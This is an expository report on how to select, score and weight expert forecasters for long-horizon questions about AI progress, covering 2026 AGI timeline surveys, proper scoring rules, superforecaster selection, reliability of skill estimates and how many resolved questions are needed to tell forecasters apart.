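# Selecting and weighting expert forecasters on long-horizon questions about AI progress

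## Whose forecasts to trust when the answer is years away

Forecasts of AI progress come from surveys of specialists, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, models that extend past trends and, lately, AI systems themselves. Governments, companies and funders who plan around these forecasts have to choose which ones to use and how much weight to give each. The usual rule is to trust whoever has been right before, which works well for tomorrow's weather but badly for questions whose answers are twenty years away. Many of the questions people most want answered about AI are of that kind.

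Forecasts made in 2026 differ widely. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it surveys monthly, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning roughly AI that beats skilled professionals at almost any desk job. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median answer of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their top forecasting records rather than for knowledge of AI. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. In November, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, in which Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown.

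### Different milestones, and the gap that remains

These forecasts concern different events. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labor. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of LEAP's panelists agree that it exists.

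The AI Futures Project's "Superhuman AI Researcher" is a narrower milestone than LEAP's AGI. It is roughly the point at which an AI company would rather keep the AI and fire all its human researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A system could meet this definition while being mediocre at law or accounting, so someone could consistently expect it in 2027 and LEAP's AGI much later.

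But Lifland and colleagues also forecast a broader milestone, AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. On ability alone, that is a higher bar than LEAP's, yet the LEAP panel gives much lower probabilities for its own bar. Its median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does come, a 25% chance of it coming by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039, though this is approximate because the expert with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other. Price, commercial release and the panel's slowness to agree could account for a few years of the difference, but it is hard to see how they could account for two decades.

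Timing explains some of the difference between the two groups' forecasts. LEAP's panelists answered in spring, while the AI Futures Project changed its forecast in November. It did so mainly because METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with AI itself causing most of the speedup. But the two groups already disagreed in spring. On April 2, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 for a lesser milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

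Wording can move forecast dates by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers directed and checked, describes this survey and finds that definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training, in the same organizations, looking at the same data, still come to very different conclusions.

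A reader with a decision to make therefore still has to weight the sources, even after reconciling their definitions. Suppose a funder is choosing whether to spend a budget within two years or spread it over fifteen. The funder treats the two broad milestones as one and takes 50% as the AI Futures Project's chance of arrival before 2028. The panel gave no figure for a date that early, so the funder guesses 4%. Weighting the two sources equally gives 27%, while giving the panel nine times the weight gives about 9%. The choice of weights alone could easily change how the funder spends the budget.

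### Questions and resolutions

A forecasting question specifies an event or a quantity, a date, and a rule for deciding what happened. Resolution means using that rule to settle the question once the outcome is known. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) show LEAP panelists the rule before they answer. Otherwise, people with opposite views could read the question differently and each claim to have been right. Such rules are hard to write, and the researchers had to drop a question about AI use in school lessons because respondents had misread it.

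For a yes/no event, a forecaster gives a probability. The median LEAP expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. (AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.) For a quantity, a forecaster gives quantiles, usually the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be at or below the 25th percentile. The panel's median answers for the share of US work hours that generative AI would assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28% at those three percentiles. For the AGI question, forecasters gave a probability that it would arrive before 2100 and then quantiles for the year.

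### Scoring a forecast

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The two most common rules for yes/no questions are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Write *p* for the probability the forecaster gave, and *o* for the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = −ln(*p*) if the event happened, −ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

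Lower Brier and log scores are better in the forms used here. The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, though some authors use a version that runs from 0 to 2. The log score has no upper limit. A forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, the expected score is

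*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

= (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term does not depend on the report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when *p* = *q*. Many sensible-looking rules do not have this property. Suppose the score were the gap between *p* and *o*, without the square. A forecaster who believes 70% would then expect a score of 0.42 from reporting 70% and 0.30 from reporting 100%, so exaggerating would improve the expected score. This matters when money depends on the score, as in LEAP, where the researchers use proper scoring rules to award prizes for accuracy on top of a flat fee.

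Here are two invented forecasters on three questions:

| Question | Outcome | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Brier, A | Brier, B | Log, A | Log, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 80% | 95% | 0.040 | 0.003 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| 2 | No | 30% | 10% | 0.090 | 0.010 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| 3 | Yes | 60% | 20% | 0.160 | 0.640 | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Average | | | | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.36 | 0.59 |

B was closer on two of the three questions but still did worse overall because of one confident miss. Answering 50% to everything would have earned a Brier score of 0.25, only slightly worse than B's. The choice of scoring rule matters most for confident misses. If B had said 2% on the last question instead of 20%, the average Brier score would have risen by about half, to 0.32, while the average log score would have more than doubled, to 1.36. This is a reason to prefer the log score for anyone who cares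 a lot about events that forecasters had nearly ruled out.

### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster's score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. For example, events that a well-calibrated forecaster calls 30% likely happen about 30% of the time. Discrimination is how well the forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

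A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination at all. Suppose 100 questions each ask whether a particular benchmark record will fall within three months, and 30 resolve yes. Someone who knows only that overall rate and answers 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't distinguish the records that will fall from those that won't. Their Brier score is 0.21. Another forecaster gives 90% to 20 of the records, of which 18 fall, and 15% to the other 80, of which 12 fall. This forecaster is just as well calibrated, so the improvement in their score, to 0.12, comes entirely from discrimination.

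Neither virtue can be judged from a single answer. If AGI arrives in 2030, the LEAP expert who gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039 will have had a bad result but not an impossible one. We would need many other forecasts by the same person to know whether events they give a 25% chance happen about a quarter of the time.

### The candidates

Domain experts, people chosen for their knowledge of the subject, are the obvious place to start. For their LEAP surveys, Murphy and colleagues recruited experts whom a government would be likely to consult. By the third survey, 339 had taken part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. They receive about $167 per survey, which has five or six questions and takes the median expert 44 minutes. LEAP began in June 2025 and is due to run for at least three years, repeating some questions to track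 how the experts' views change.

The panel also includes 60 superforecasters, most of whom finished a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament in the top 2% of participants. They spend longer on each survey, a median of 90 minutes. Their advantage is a record of accurate forecasts, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

About 1,400 members of the public also answer, and they tend to expect slower progress. In the spring 2026 survey, the public's median date for AI that succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters. A crowd like this can serve as a baseline, since a panel of specialists is worth paying for only if it forecasts more accurately than the crowd.

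Even someone who relies on a simple extrapolation is trusting a forecaster's judgment about where on the trend the milestone lies. Several of the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are extrapolations of this kind. A straight line through the recent rate of progress puts the Superhuman AI Researcher before the end of 2027, and an exponential curve through AI company staff's own reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. In April, Kokotajlo changed his estimate of how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could replace a company's software engineers. He cut it from three years of human work to one because a new model had impressed him. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear what length of task, if any, was the right one.

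AI systems are the newest candidates. On ForecastBench, which compares AI forecasters with superforecasters, several systems now score so close to the humans that the difference could be chance (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). But the institute last collected the superforecasters' answers in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable with time. More recent evidence points the same way. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far from statistically significant.

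It is much less clear whether that skill extends to forecasting AI. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. One of his examples is that in summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. A 5% forecast for an event that then happens gets a Brier score of 0.90. One such miss proves little, since one in twenty events given a 5% chance should happen, but repeated misses in the same direction are more worrying.

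### Two decisions and one obstacle

Anyone who uses these forecasts is choosing, knowingly or not, whom to include and how much weight to give each person or method. Quoting the AI Futures Project means including only six authors. Quoting LEAP's median expert means including hundreds of people, with weights that the researchers chose. They give the four professions equal weight. They also give less weight to people with ties to effective altruism, a movement to direct resources toward doing the most good, because such people made up 28% of respondents but only 14% of the target group. These adjustments make the panel resemble the specialists whom the institute set out to survey. They don't account for forecasting skill, and they barely change the results.

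The choice of experts matters a good deal. Murphy and colleagues found that 49% of the total variation in the experts' quantile forecasts came from uncertainty within each expert's own answer and 51% from disagreement between experts. If there were a sound way to tell which experts to listen to, that disagreement could shrink.

It is hard to know whose long-range forecasts to trust because few long-range questions have resolved. Forecasting in general has plenty of data. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions, over horizons from hours to years, in which crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened. Long-range forecasts about AI have no comparable record. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) gathered 169 superforecasters and domain experts in 2022 to forecast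 threats to humanity, including AI, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* could draw on only 38 questions, all of which had resolved within about three years. LEAP is newer, and its first questions came due only at the end of 2025, although the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* already notes that benchmark results had outpaced most panelists' near-term expectations. On AGI itself, no forecasts have resolved, and Sarma and colleagues see no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers against superforecasters.

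Murphy and colleagues suggest finding out who is accurate on questions that resolve soon and relying on those people for the distant ones. That assumes the same people are good at both. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* that it expects to learn how short-run accuracy relates to accuracy over five to eight years when the XPT's 2030 questions resolve. That will be about three years after the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers.

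## Measuring forecasting skill from resolved questions

Superforecasters got their name from the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers ran from 2011 to 2015. The project beat four other teams in a tournament that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research funder for the US intelligence agencies, set up to improve forecasts of world events. The questions ranged from the price of Brent crude oil to changes of leadership in Zimbabwe. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that the project's best pooled forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of daily forecasts, though that figure counts a 51% forecast the same as a 99% one.

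Much of what researchers know about measuring forecasting skill comes from this project's data. Most of its questions resolved within a year, so the data show how well the usual method works when there are many outcomes to score.

### From thousands of volunteers to the top 2%

Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, give a recipe for anyone with enough time and money. Start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve in the next six to nine months, and pick the top 2% once all the outcomes are known. The Good Judgment Project did roughly this in each of its four seasons. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd prediction systems*, describe the steps:

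1. The project recruited volunteers through email lists, professional societies, alumni associations and word of mouth. They needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests before they started.
2. It gave them questions in small batches throughout the season. The four seasons had 85, 114, 147 and 136 questions that resolved, and the median question stayed open for 82 days.
3. It scored every forecaster on every day that a question was open. People could change their forecasts as often as they liked, and an old forecast stood until they did. The daily Brier scores, averaged, gave the score for the question.
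4. It filled the gaps. For the days before someone's first forecast, and for questions they never answered, it gave them the average score of the active forecasters in their experimental group.
5. It ranked people within each group by their average across questions, and invited the top 2% to become superforecasters the next season.

The fourth step gives forecasters an average mark for each question they skip. Without it, someone could reach the top of the ranking by answering only three easy questions. Forecasters who expect to do worse than average early on can still exploit this by waiting for news to make the answer clearer. The step also pulls good forecasters who answer few questions toward the middle of the ranking.

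*Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that the project's organizers picked questions to which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. A superforecaster's record on these questions is therefore little evidence of how well they can tell a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

### Why raw scores mislead

Most forecasting platforms let people choose which questions to answer and when, so average Brier scores reward good choices of question and timing as well as good forecasts. Suppose Carla answers only easy questions, on which the average forecaster scores 0.05, and gets 0.06. Dan answers only hard ones, on which the average is 0.30, and gets 0.24. Carla's raw score is a quarter of Dan's, and lower is better, but she did worse than the average forecaster on her questions while Dan beat the average on his.

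The date of a forecast also distorts comparisons of skill. Whether a government will fall by June 30 is much easier to predict on June 29 than in March, so someone who forecasts late will look more skilled than they are. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, found that average accuracy rose steadily over the last 12 weeks before a question resolved.

The simplest correction is to standardize. For each question, take the forecaster's mean daily Brier score, subtract the average of that score across forecasters, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the forecasters' scores are spread:

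Standardized score = (forecaster's score on the question − average score on the question) / standard deviation of scores on the question

The forecaster's overall score is the average of these standardized scores across questions, and lower is better. If the standard deviation is 0.02 on Carla's questions and 0.10 on Dan's, she gets +0.5 and he gets −0.6. Atanasov and Himmelstein use Brier scores that range from 0 to 2, but the standardized score is the same on either scale.

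Standardizing scores has weaknesses too. The average depends on who else answered, so it is harder to score well on a question that attracts strong forecasters. Forecasters who answer late keep their advantage unless someone fills in scores for the days they missed. Every question also counts equally, even though some reveal much more about skill than others.

### Item response models

Designers of school and admissions tests have long dealt with questions of unequal value. Their method, item response theory, estimates the skill of each person and the properties of each question at the same time. A common version gives the probability that person *j* answers question *i* correctly as

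P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*ᵢ(*θ*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ)))

Here *θ* is the person's skill, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The question's difficulty, *b*, is the skill level at which someone has an even chance of getting it right. The question's discrimination, *a*, is how sharply the chance of a right answer rises with skill around that level. (This is a property of a question, unlike a forecaster's discrimination.) With *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, a person one standard deviation above average has an 88% chance of being right and a person one below has a 12% chance, so one answer is quite informative about skill. With *a* = 0.3, the chances are 57% and 43%, and one answer is almost uninformative.

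Forecasts aren't simply right or wrong, so Himmelstein and colleagues had to adapt the model. They converted Brier scores into a measure of accuracy with a less lopsided distribution, and let the expected accuracy on each question rise as its resolution approached. Then they tested the result on the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's follow-up tournament of 2018 and 2019. Using the first 80 questions of the first season, they tried to predict who would do well on the rest. With item response scores their statistical model explained 57% of the variation between forecasters, compared with 34% using ordinary standardized scores. (Both versions also used test results, activity and demographics.)

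A simpler regression that adjusts for the question and the date came close to the item response model, explaining 41% in that analysis. When the researchers tested predictions on new questions, the two did not differ significantly in either season. The regression runs in seconds, while the item response model can take an hour. For most purposes, correcting for question and date in some sensible way is probably enough.

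### How stable is skill?

A ranking helps in choosing forecasters only if roughly the same people would rank highest on different questions. The usual check is reliability, the correlation between people's scores on one set of questions and their scores on another. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the first set perfectly predict scores on the second, and 0 would mean that they don't predict them at all.

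Atanasov and Himmelstein collected the main estimates, which vary a lot:

| Data | What the researchers compared | Forecasters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment Project, four seasons | Standardized scores on random halves, about 21 questions each | 515 | 0.75 |
| Good Judgment Project, seasons 2 and 3 | End-of-season ranks | 412 | 0.37 |
| Good Judgment Project, seasons 3 and 4 | End-of-season ranks | 244 | 0.44 |
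| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, season 1 | Scores on the first and last 94 questions to resolve | 326 | 0.36 |
| Hybrid Forecasting Competition, season 2 | Scores on the first and last 199 questions to resolve | 547 | 0.54 |

The highest figure comes from splitting questions at random, which is the easiest test because both halves cover the same months. Someone who had plenty of free time that year will do well on both halves, as will someone with a lucky hunch about a crisis that several questions touched on. Comparing one season with the next removes most of these shared influences.

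The season-to-season correlations are probably too low to represent all forecasters, because Atanasov and colleagues left out anyone who had become a superforecaster. They had little choice, since superforecasters moved into different working conditions, but excluding the top of the range lowers a correlation. Height, for example, would predict success at basketball less well among only people under six feet. Kokotajlo cites a year-to-year correlation of 0.65 across all the project's forecasters.

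The two seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition differ mainly in how many questions each person answered. The first season used unpaid volunteers, who answered an average of 14 questions, or about seven in each half. The second used paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had to make at least five forecasts in each weekly session and answered an average of 55 questions. Luck averages out better over more answers, so I would not read the gap between 0.36 and 0.54 as a sign that volunteers are less consistent.

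Even a correlation of 0.65 leaves a lot of room for luck. It implies that people who finish two standard deviations above average one year will, on average, finish about 1.3 above it the next. If scores follow a bell curve, only about 27% of one year's top 2% would be in the top 2% again. Yet Kokotajlo reports that about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from year to year, and takes this as proof that their success wasn't mostly luck. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless something besides individual skill kept people at the top. Teamwork may have helped, since the project put superforecasters together in teams where they could share information. The rule for keeping the title may also have raised the figure, since according to Atanasov and colleagues, superforecasters kept it unless they dropped out or asked to rejoin the ordinary crowd. The 70% figure is therefore weak evidence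 about how stable skill is.

### Do superforecasters beat experts?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they beat professional intelligence analysts by 30%. In a November 2013 *Washington Post* column, David Ignatius wrote that the top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for analysts with access to secret data. People who repeat the claim usually cite a study by Seth Goldstein, an IARPA program manager, and colleagues, who compared one of the Good Judgment Project's pooled forecasts with a prediction market inside the US intelligence community. Traders in such a market buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price implies the event's probability. On 139 questions, the pooled forecast was 34.7% more accurate than the market.

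*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), a review of this evidence by the research consultancy Arb, argues that much of the gap may have come from how the project combined its forecasts. The winning method gave more weight to people with good records and test scores, then pushed the result toward 0% or 100%. When the project's forecasters traded in their own prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts. Nobody applied the winning method to the analysts' forecasts, so nobody knows how much of the gap would have remained.

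A reader of the review then spotted a more basic problem, which the reviewers had also missed. The winning pool combined a few dozen superforecasters with a much larger number of ordinary forecasters, rather than only superforecasters. Good Judgment, the company that carries on the project's work, confirmed this, and the reviewers corrected their text. Two years later, Atanasov and colleagues repeated the mistake, citing Goldstein's study as showing that elite forecasters in teams were more accurate than analysts.

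Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, agree that there are no data comparing superforecasters directly with the analysts. They offer an indirect comparison: in the year after one method beat the analysts, a prediction market made up only of superforecasters did about as well as that method. This is suggestive, but it links two different years and two different sets of questions, and failing to find a significant difference between two methods doesn't show that they are equally good. They also point out that fewer than 20% of the study's questions had closed when Ignatius's column appeared, so the column can't have been based on the full results.

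It is also unclear whether the analysts were domain experts on these questions. A commenter on Arb's review pointed out that a specialist in Horn of Africa politics might have been forecasting the price of the ruble.

It is also unclear how the analysts' market compares with their ordinary work. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, found the market more accurate than written intelligence reports. But the reports used phrases such as "it is likely that", so five outside analysts converted these into probabilities after giving their own forecasts. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is…*, objected that the scores for the converted probabilities had a correlation of 0.98 with the scores for the outside analysts' own forecasts. The reports' scores may therefore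 reflect the outside analysts' forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

In their review, technicalities and colleagues were 99% confident that top forecasters beat the general public and 95% confident that they beat simple models. They found surprisingly few studies that compared forecasters with experts. The best one found that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well, and an unpublished extension of another found that forecasters had an edge of about 3%. The reviewers were also 40% confident that expertise might help more in complex fields such as machine learning. They spent only 2.1 person-weeks on the review, so it may have missed something, but the burden of proof is now on anyone who says that superforecasters beat experts in general.

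### Small elite crowds

The evidence that superforecasters beat ordinary tournament forecasters is much better. In the project's fourth season, Atanasov and colleagues compared elite and ordinary crowds on the same 136 questions. Some people traded in prediction markets. Others took part in prediction polls, where forecasters state their probabilities directly and an algorithm combines them. These are the Brier scores of the combined forecasts, on the scale from 0 to 2:

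| | Elite crowd | Ordinary crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction polls | 0.156 (139 people) | 0.203 (430 people) |
| Prediction markets | 0.173 (122 people) | 0.215 (404 people) |

The elite crowds outperformed the ordinary ones by 23% in polls and 20% in markets, despite being less than a third of the size. Using polls or markets made no significant difference. Who took part also mattered more than how the researchers combined the answers, since a simple average of the elite polls beat the best algorithm applied to the ordinary ones. Two elite teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, were enough to beat the full ordinary crowd.

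The elite advantage came entirely from discrimination, since both kinds of crowd were about equally well calibrated.

Picking the top 2% may explain only part of the improvement. Superforecasters had worked in teams and could attend workshops with their travel paid, and many chose which system to use in the fourth season. About 62% of the ordinary forecasters had only just joined, so the comparison is partly between experienced people and beginners. The elite traders worked alone in their market that season, so teamwork is unlikely to explain the whole gap, although they may have learned from earlier seasons.

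Markets ranked ordinary forecasters less consistently than polls did. Season-to-season correlations for market earnings were only 0.25 and 0.18, probably because one large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the season. Still, the top traders did as well as the top poll forecasters when both groups joined the elite polls the next season, so a noisy ranking can apparently still be used to identify good forecasters at the top.

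### Prizes that reward exaggeration

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their true beliefs, but they can sometimes improve their chance of coming first by misreporting them. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two people forecast one event and the better score wins a prize. Ann believes the chance is 80%, and Bob says 90%. If Ann reports 80%, she wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95%, she wins if the event happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

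Some forecasters choose their entries to improve their chance of a high rank, even at the expense of accuracy. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, held on the data science platform Kaggle, after modeling what other contestants were likely to submit and searching for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The Good Judgment Project's cutoff at the top 2% created a similar temptation, since superforecasters gained status and free travel to a conference. Such a ranking can pick out people who exaggerated and got lucky, although they should fall back on new questions.

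Arb's reviewers noted that the project's daily scoring also rewarded a subtler kind of exaggeration. For example, a question might be about whether an event will happen within two days. If the event has a 20% chance of happening on the first day and, failing that, a 20% chance on the second, the true chance at the start is 36%. The first day's forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens that day, because the question then closes, but only half the score otherwise. Because the first forecast counts for more when the event happens early, a forecaster gets the best expected score by forecasting 47% on the first day.

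Witkowski and colleagues prove that no forecasting contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honest reporting strictly better than every alternative. The intuition is that such a contest has only finitely many possible outcomes, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth.

Their remedy is a lottery in which better scores buy better odds. With *n* forecasters and one event, each person's chance of winning is

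(1/*n*) × (1 + own score − average score of the others)

where the score is 1 − (*p* − *o*)², so that higher is better. These chances always add up to 1. Nothing Ann reports can change Bob's score, so she maximizes her chance of winning by maximizing her own expected score, and a proper scoring rule makes that the honest choice. In the example, honesty gives her a 50.5% chance by her own reckoning, and saying 95% lowers it to 49.4%.

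The drawback, as those numbers also show, is that with one question the lottery is close to a coin toss. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of questions grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster wins approaches 100%. But honesty is guaranteed to be the best strategy only if forecasters think the questions are independent, so that learning one answer wouldn't change their forecasts on the others. Questions about AI progress will often fail to meet this condition, since a surprising result on one benchmark is a reason to expect surprises on the rest.

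## How many resolved questions it takes to tell forecasters apart

A good forecaster can lose to a worse one through bad luck, even when both are honest and the scoring rule is proper. Luck matters less as more questions resolve, but it can take hundreds of questions to tell two competent forecasters apart.

### The basic calculation

Suppose an event has a true chance *q* of happening. Elena's forecast is exactly *q*, while Frank's is *q* + *d*, so his error is *d*. Frank's Brier score minus Elena's is

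(*q* + *d* − *o*)² − (*q* − *o*)² = *d*² + 2*d*(*q* − *o*)

where *o* is the outcome (1 or 0). Elena's skill earns her an average advantage of *d*² per question. The rest, 2*d*(*q* − *o*), is luck. It averages zero in the long run, but its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is 4*d*²*q*(1 − *q*), which is large compared with the advantage. If the true chance is 50% and Frank says 60%, Elena's expected advantage is 0.01 and the standard deviation of the luck is 0.10, ten times as big.

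Averaging over *n* questions divides that standard deviation by √*n*. Statisticians often want a test that would wrongly declare two equally good forecasters different only 5% of the time, and would catch a real difference 80% of the time. For that, the expected advantage must be about 2.8 times the standard deviation of the average luck, so the number of questions is

*n* = 2.8² × 4*d*²*q*(1 − *q*) / *d*⁴ = 7.84 × 4*q*(1 − *q*) / *d*²

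When the true chance is 50%, detecting a 10-point error takes 784 questions and detecting a 20-point error takes 196. Halving the error quadruples the number of questions needed.

According to MacKay's *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a forecaster who is always 10 percentage points off has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay once won a World Cup prediction contest in the mathematics department at York by 0.002 Brier points over 64 matches. By MacKay's rule of thumb, a convincing win needs a margin of about 0.02, so the victory was probably luck.

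Elena's advantage is unrealistic, because nobody knows the true chances. If she is typically 10 points off and Frank is typically 15 points off, and their errors are independent, her expected advantage is 0.15² − 0.10² = 0.0125. But their forecasts now differ by about 18 points on a typical question, so luck has a larger effect on the difference between their scores, and telling them apart takes about 1,600 questions.

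### Good from bad is easier than best from good

These numbers seem hard to square with the Good Judgment Project's reliability of 0.75, which came from sets of only about 21 questions. The explanation is that reliability also depends on how much the forecasters differ in skill. If *k* is the variance of luck on one question divided by the variance of true skill in the pool, then

reliability = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

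A reliability of 0.75 with 21 questions means that *k* is 7. It then takes about 27 questions to separate two people whose true skill differs by two standard deviations, such as a strong forecaster and a weak one. Separating two strong forecasters a quarter of a standard deviation apart would take about 1,760. The paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition had a lower reliability on slightly more questions, which gives a *k* of about 23 and raises the two figures to about 90 and 5,900. So a few dozen questions, or perhaps a hundred, are enough to weed out weak forecasters but far too few to rank strong ones.

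The winner of a big tournament may not be among the best forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests with 100 questions. In one-on-one comparisons, a forecaster typically off by 10 points won 78% of the time against one typically off by 15, and 99% of the time against one typically off by 30. But when 300 contestants competed at once, with typical errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points, the most accurate contestant never won, and the winner was most often around 100th in true accuracy.

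This happens because the most accurate contestants give nearly the same forecasts and so get nearly the same score. Contestants who are 10 points off err in different directions, and there are so many of them that a few will happen to err toward what occurs. Aldous concedes that real forecasters see the same evidence and tend to make the same mistakes, so the effect is probably weaker in practice. The effect also weakened in the simulations when even the best contestants made sizeable errors. Still, it is a good reason not to put much weight on who came first.

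### Shrinking a score

People at the top of a ranking are usually both skilled and lucky, and their luck doesn't carry over to the next set of questions. Statisticians call the resulting fall in their scores regression to the mean. For example, the Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest of about fifty questions for humans and bots. Only two humans and two bots from its spring 2026 top ten were in the top ten again midway through the summer, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*.

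The standard remedy is to shrink each score toward the average:

estimated skill = group average + reliability × (observed score − group average)

Suppose Grace beats the average by 1.5 standard deviations of true skill over 15 questions, and Hugo beats it by 1.0 over 150. With *k* at 23, the reliability of Grace's score is 0.39 and that of Hugo's is 0.87. Their estimated advantages are therefore 0.59 and 0.87, so Hugo is the better choice despite his lower score.

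The choice of group matters most for people with short records, because estimates of their skill lie close to the group average. Someone already known to be a superforecaster should be compared with other superforecasters. For a question about AI, the right average is that of superforecasters on AI questions, which may differ from their average on elections.

### Many questions with one cause

The calculations so far treat luck as independent across questions, which is often wrong for questions about AI. If one forecaster expects fast progress and another expects slow progress, they are in effect repeating the same bet against each other on every question.

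Let *r* be the correlation between the luck on any two questions. The variance of the average luck is then 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times what it would be if the questions were independent, so *n* questions carry only as much evidence as

effective number of questions = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation *r* were 0.2, the 38 resolved questions from the XPT would count as about 4.5 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind would hardly help, since the effective number can't exceed 1/*r*, which here is 5. If *r* were 0.05, the 38 questions would count as about 13. These values of *r* are only illustrations, and the XPT also covered subjects other than AI, which should lower the correlation. But for questions that all depend on the speed of AI progress, 0.2 doesn't seem extreme.

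With 4.5 effective questions and a *k* of 23, reliability is only 0.16. A forecaster who beat the average by two standard deviations on such a set would have an estimated advantage of about a third of a standard deviation.

Elections have the same problem. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives average Brier scores of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket, a prediction market, across 16 races. (The company assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where counting was still going on.) The superforecasters had been more confident than the market that Democrats would win Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, all of which they won. If a national swing helped Democrats everywhere, those four results are closer to one good call than to four. With an *r* of 0.2, the 16 races count as only four independent ones. Even if all 16 were independent,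 the result would be weak evidence. If the two sets of forecasts typically differed by 8 percentage points, luck alone could give the difference in average scores a standard deviation of up to 0.02, more than the observed gap of 0.015.

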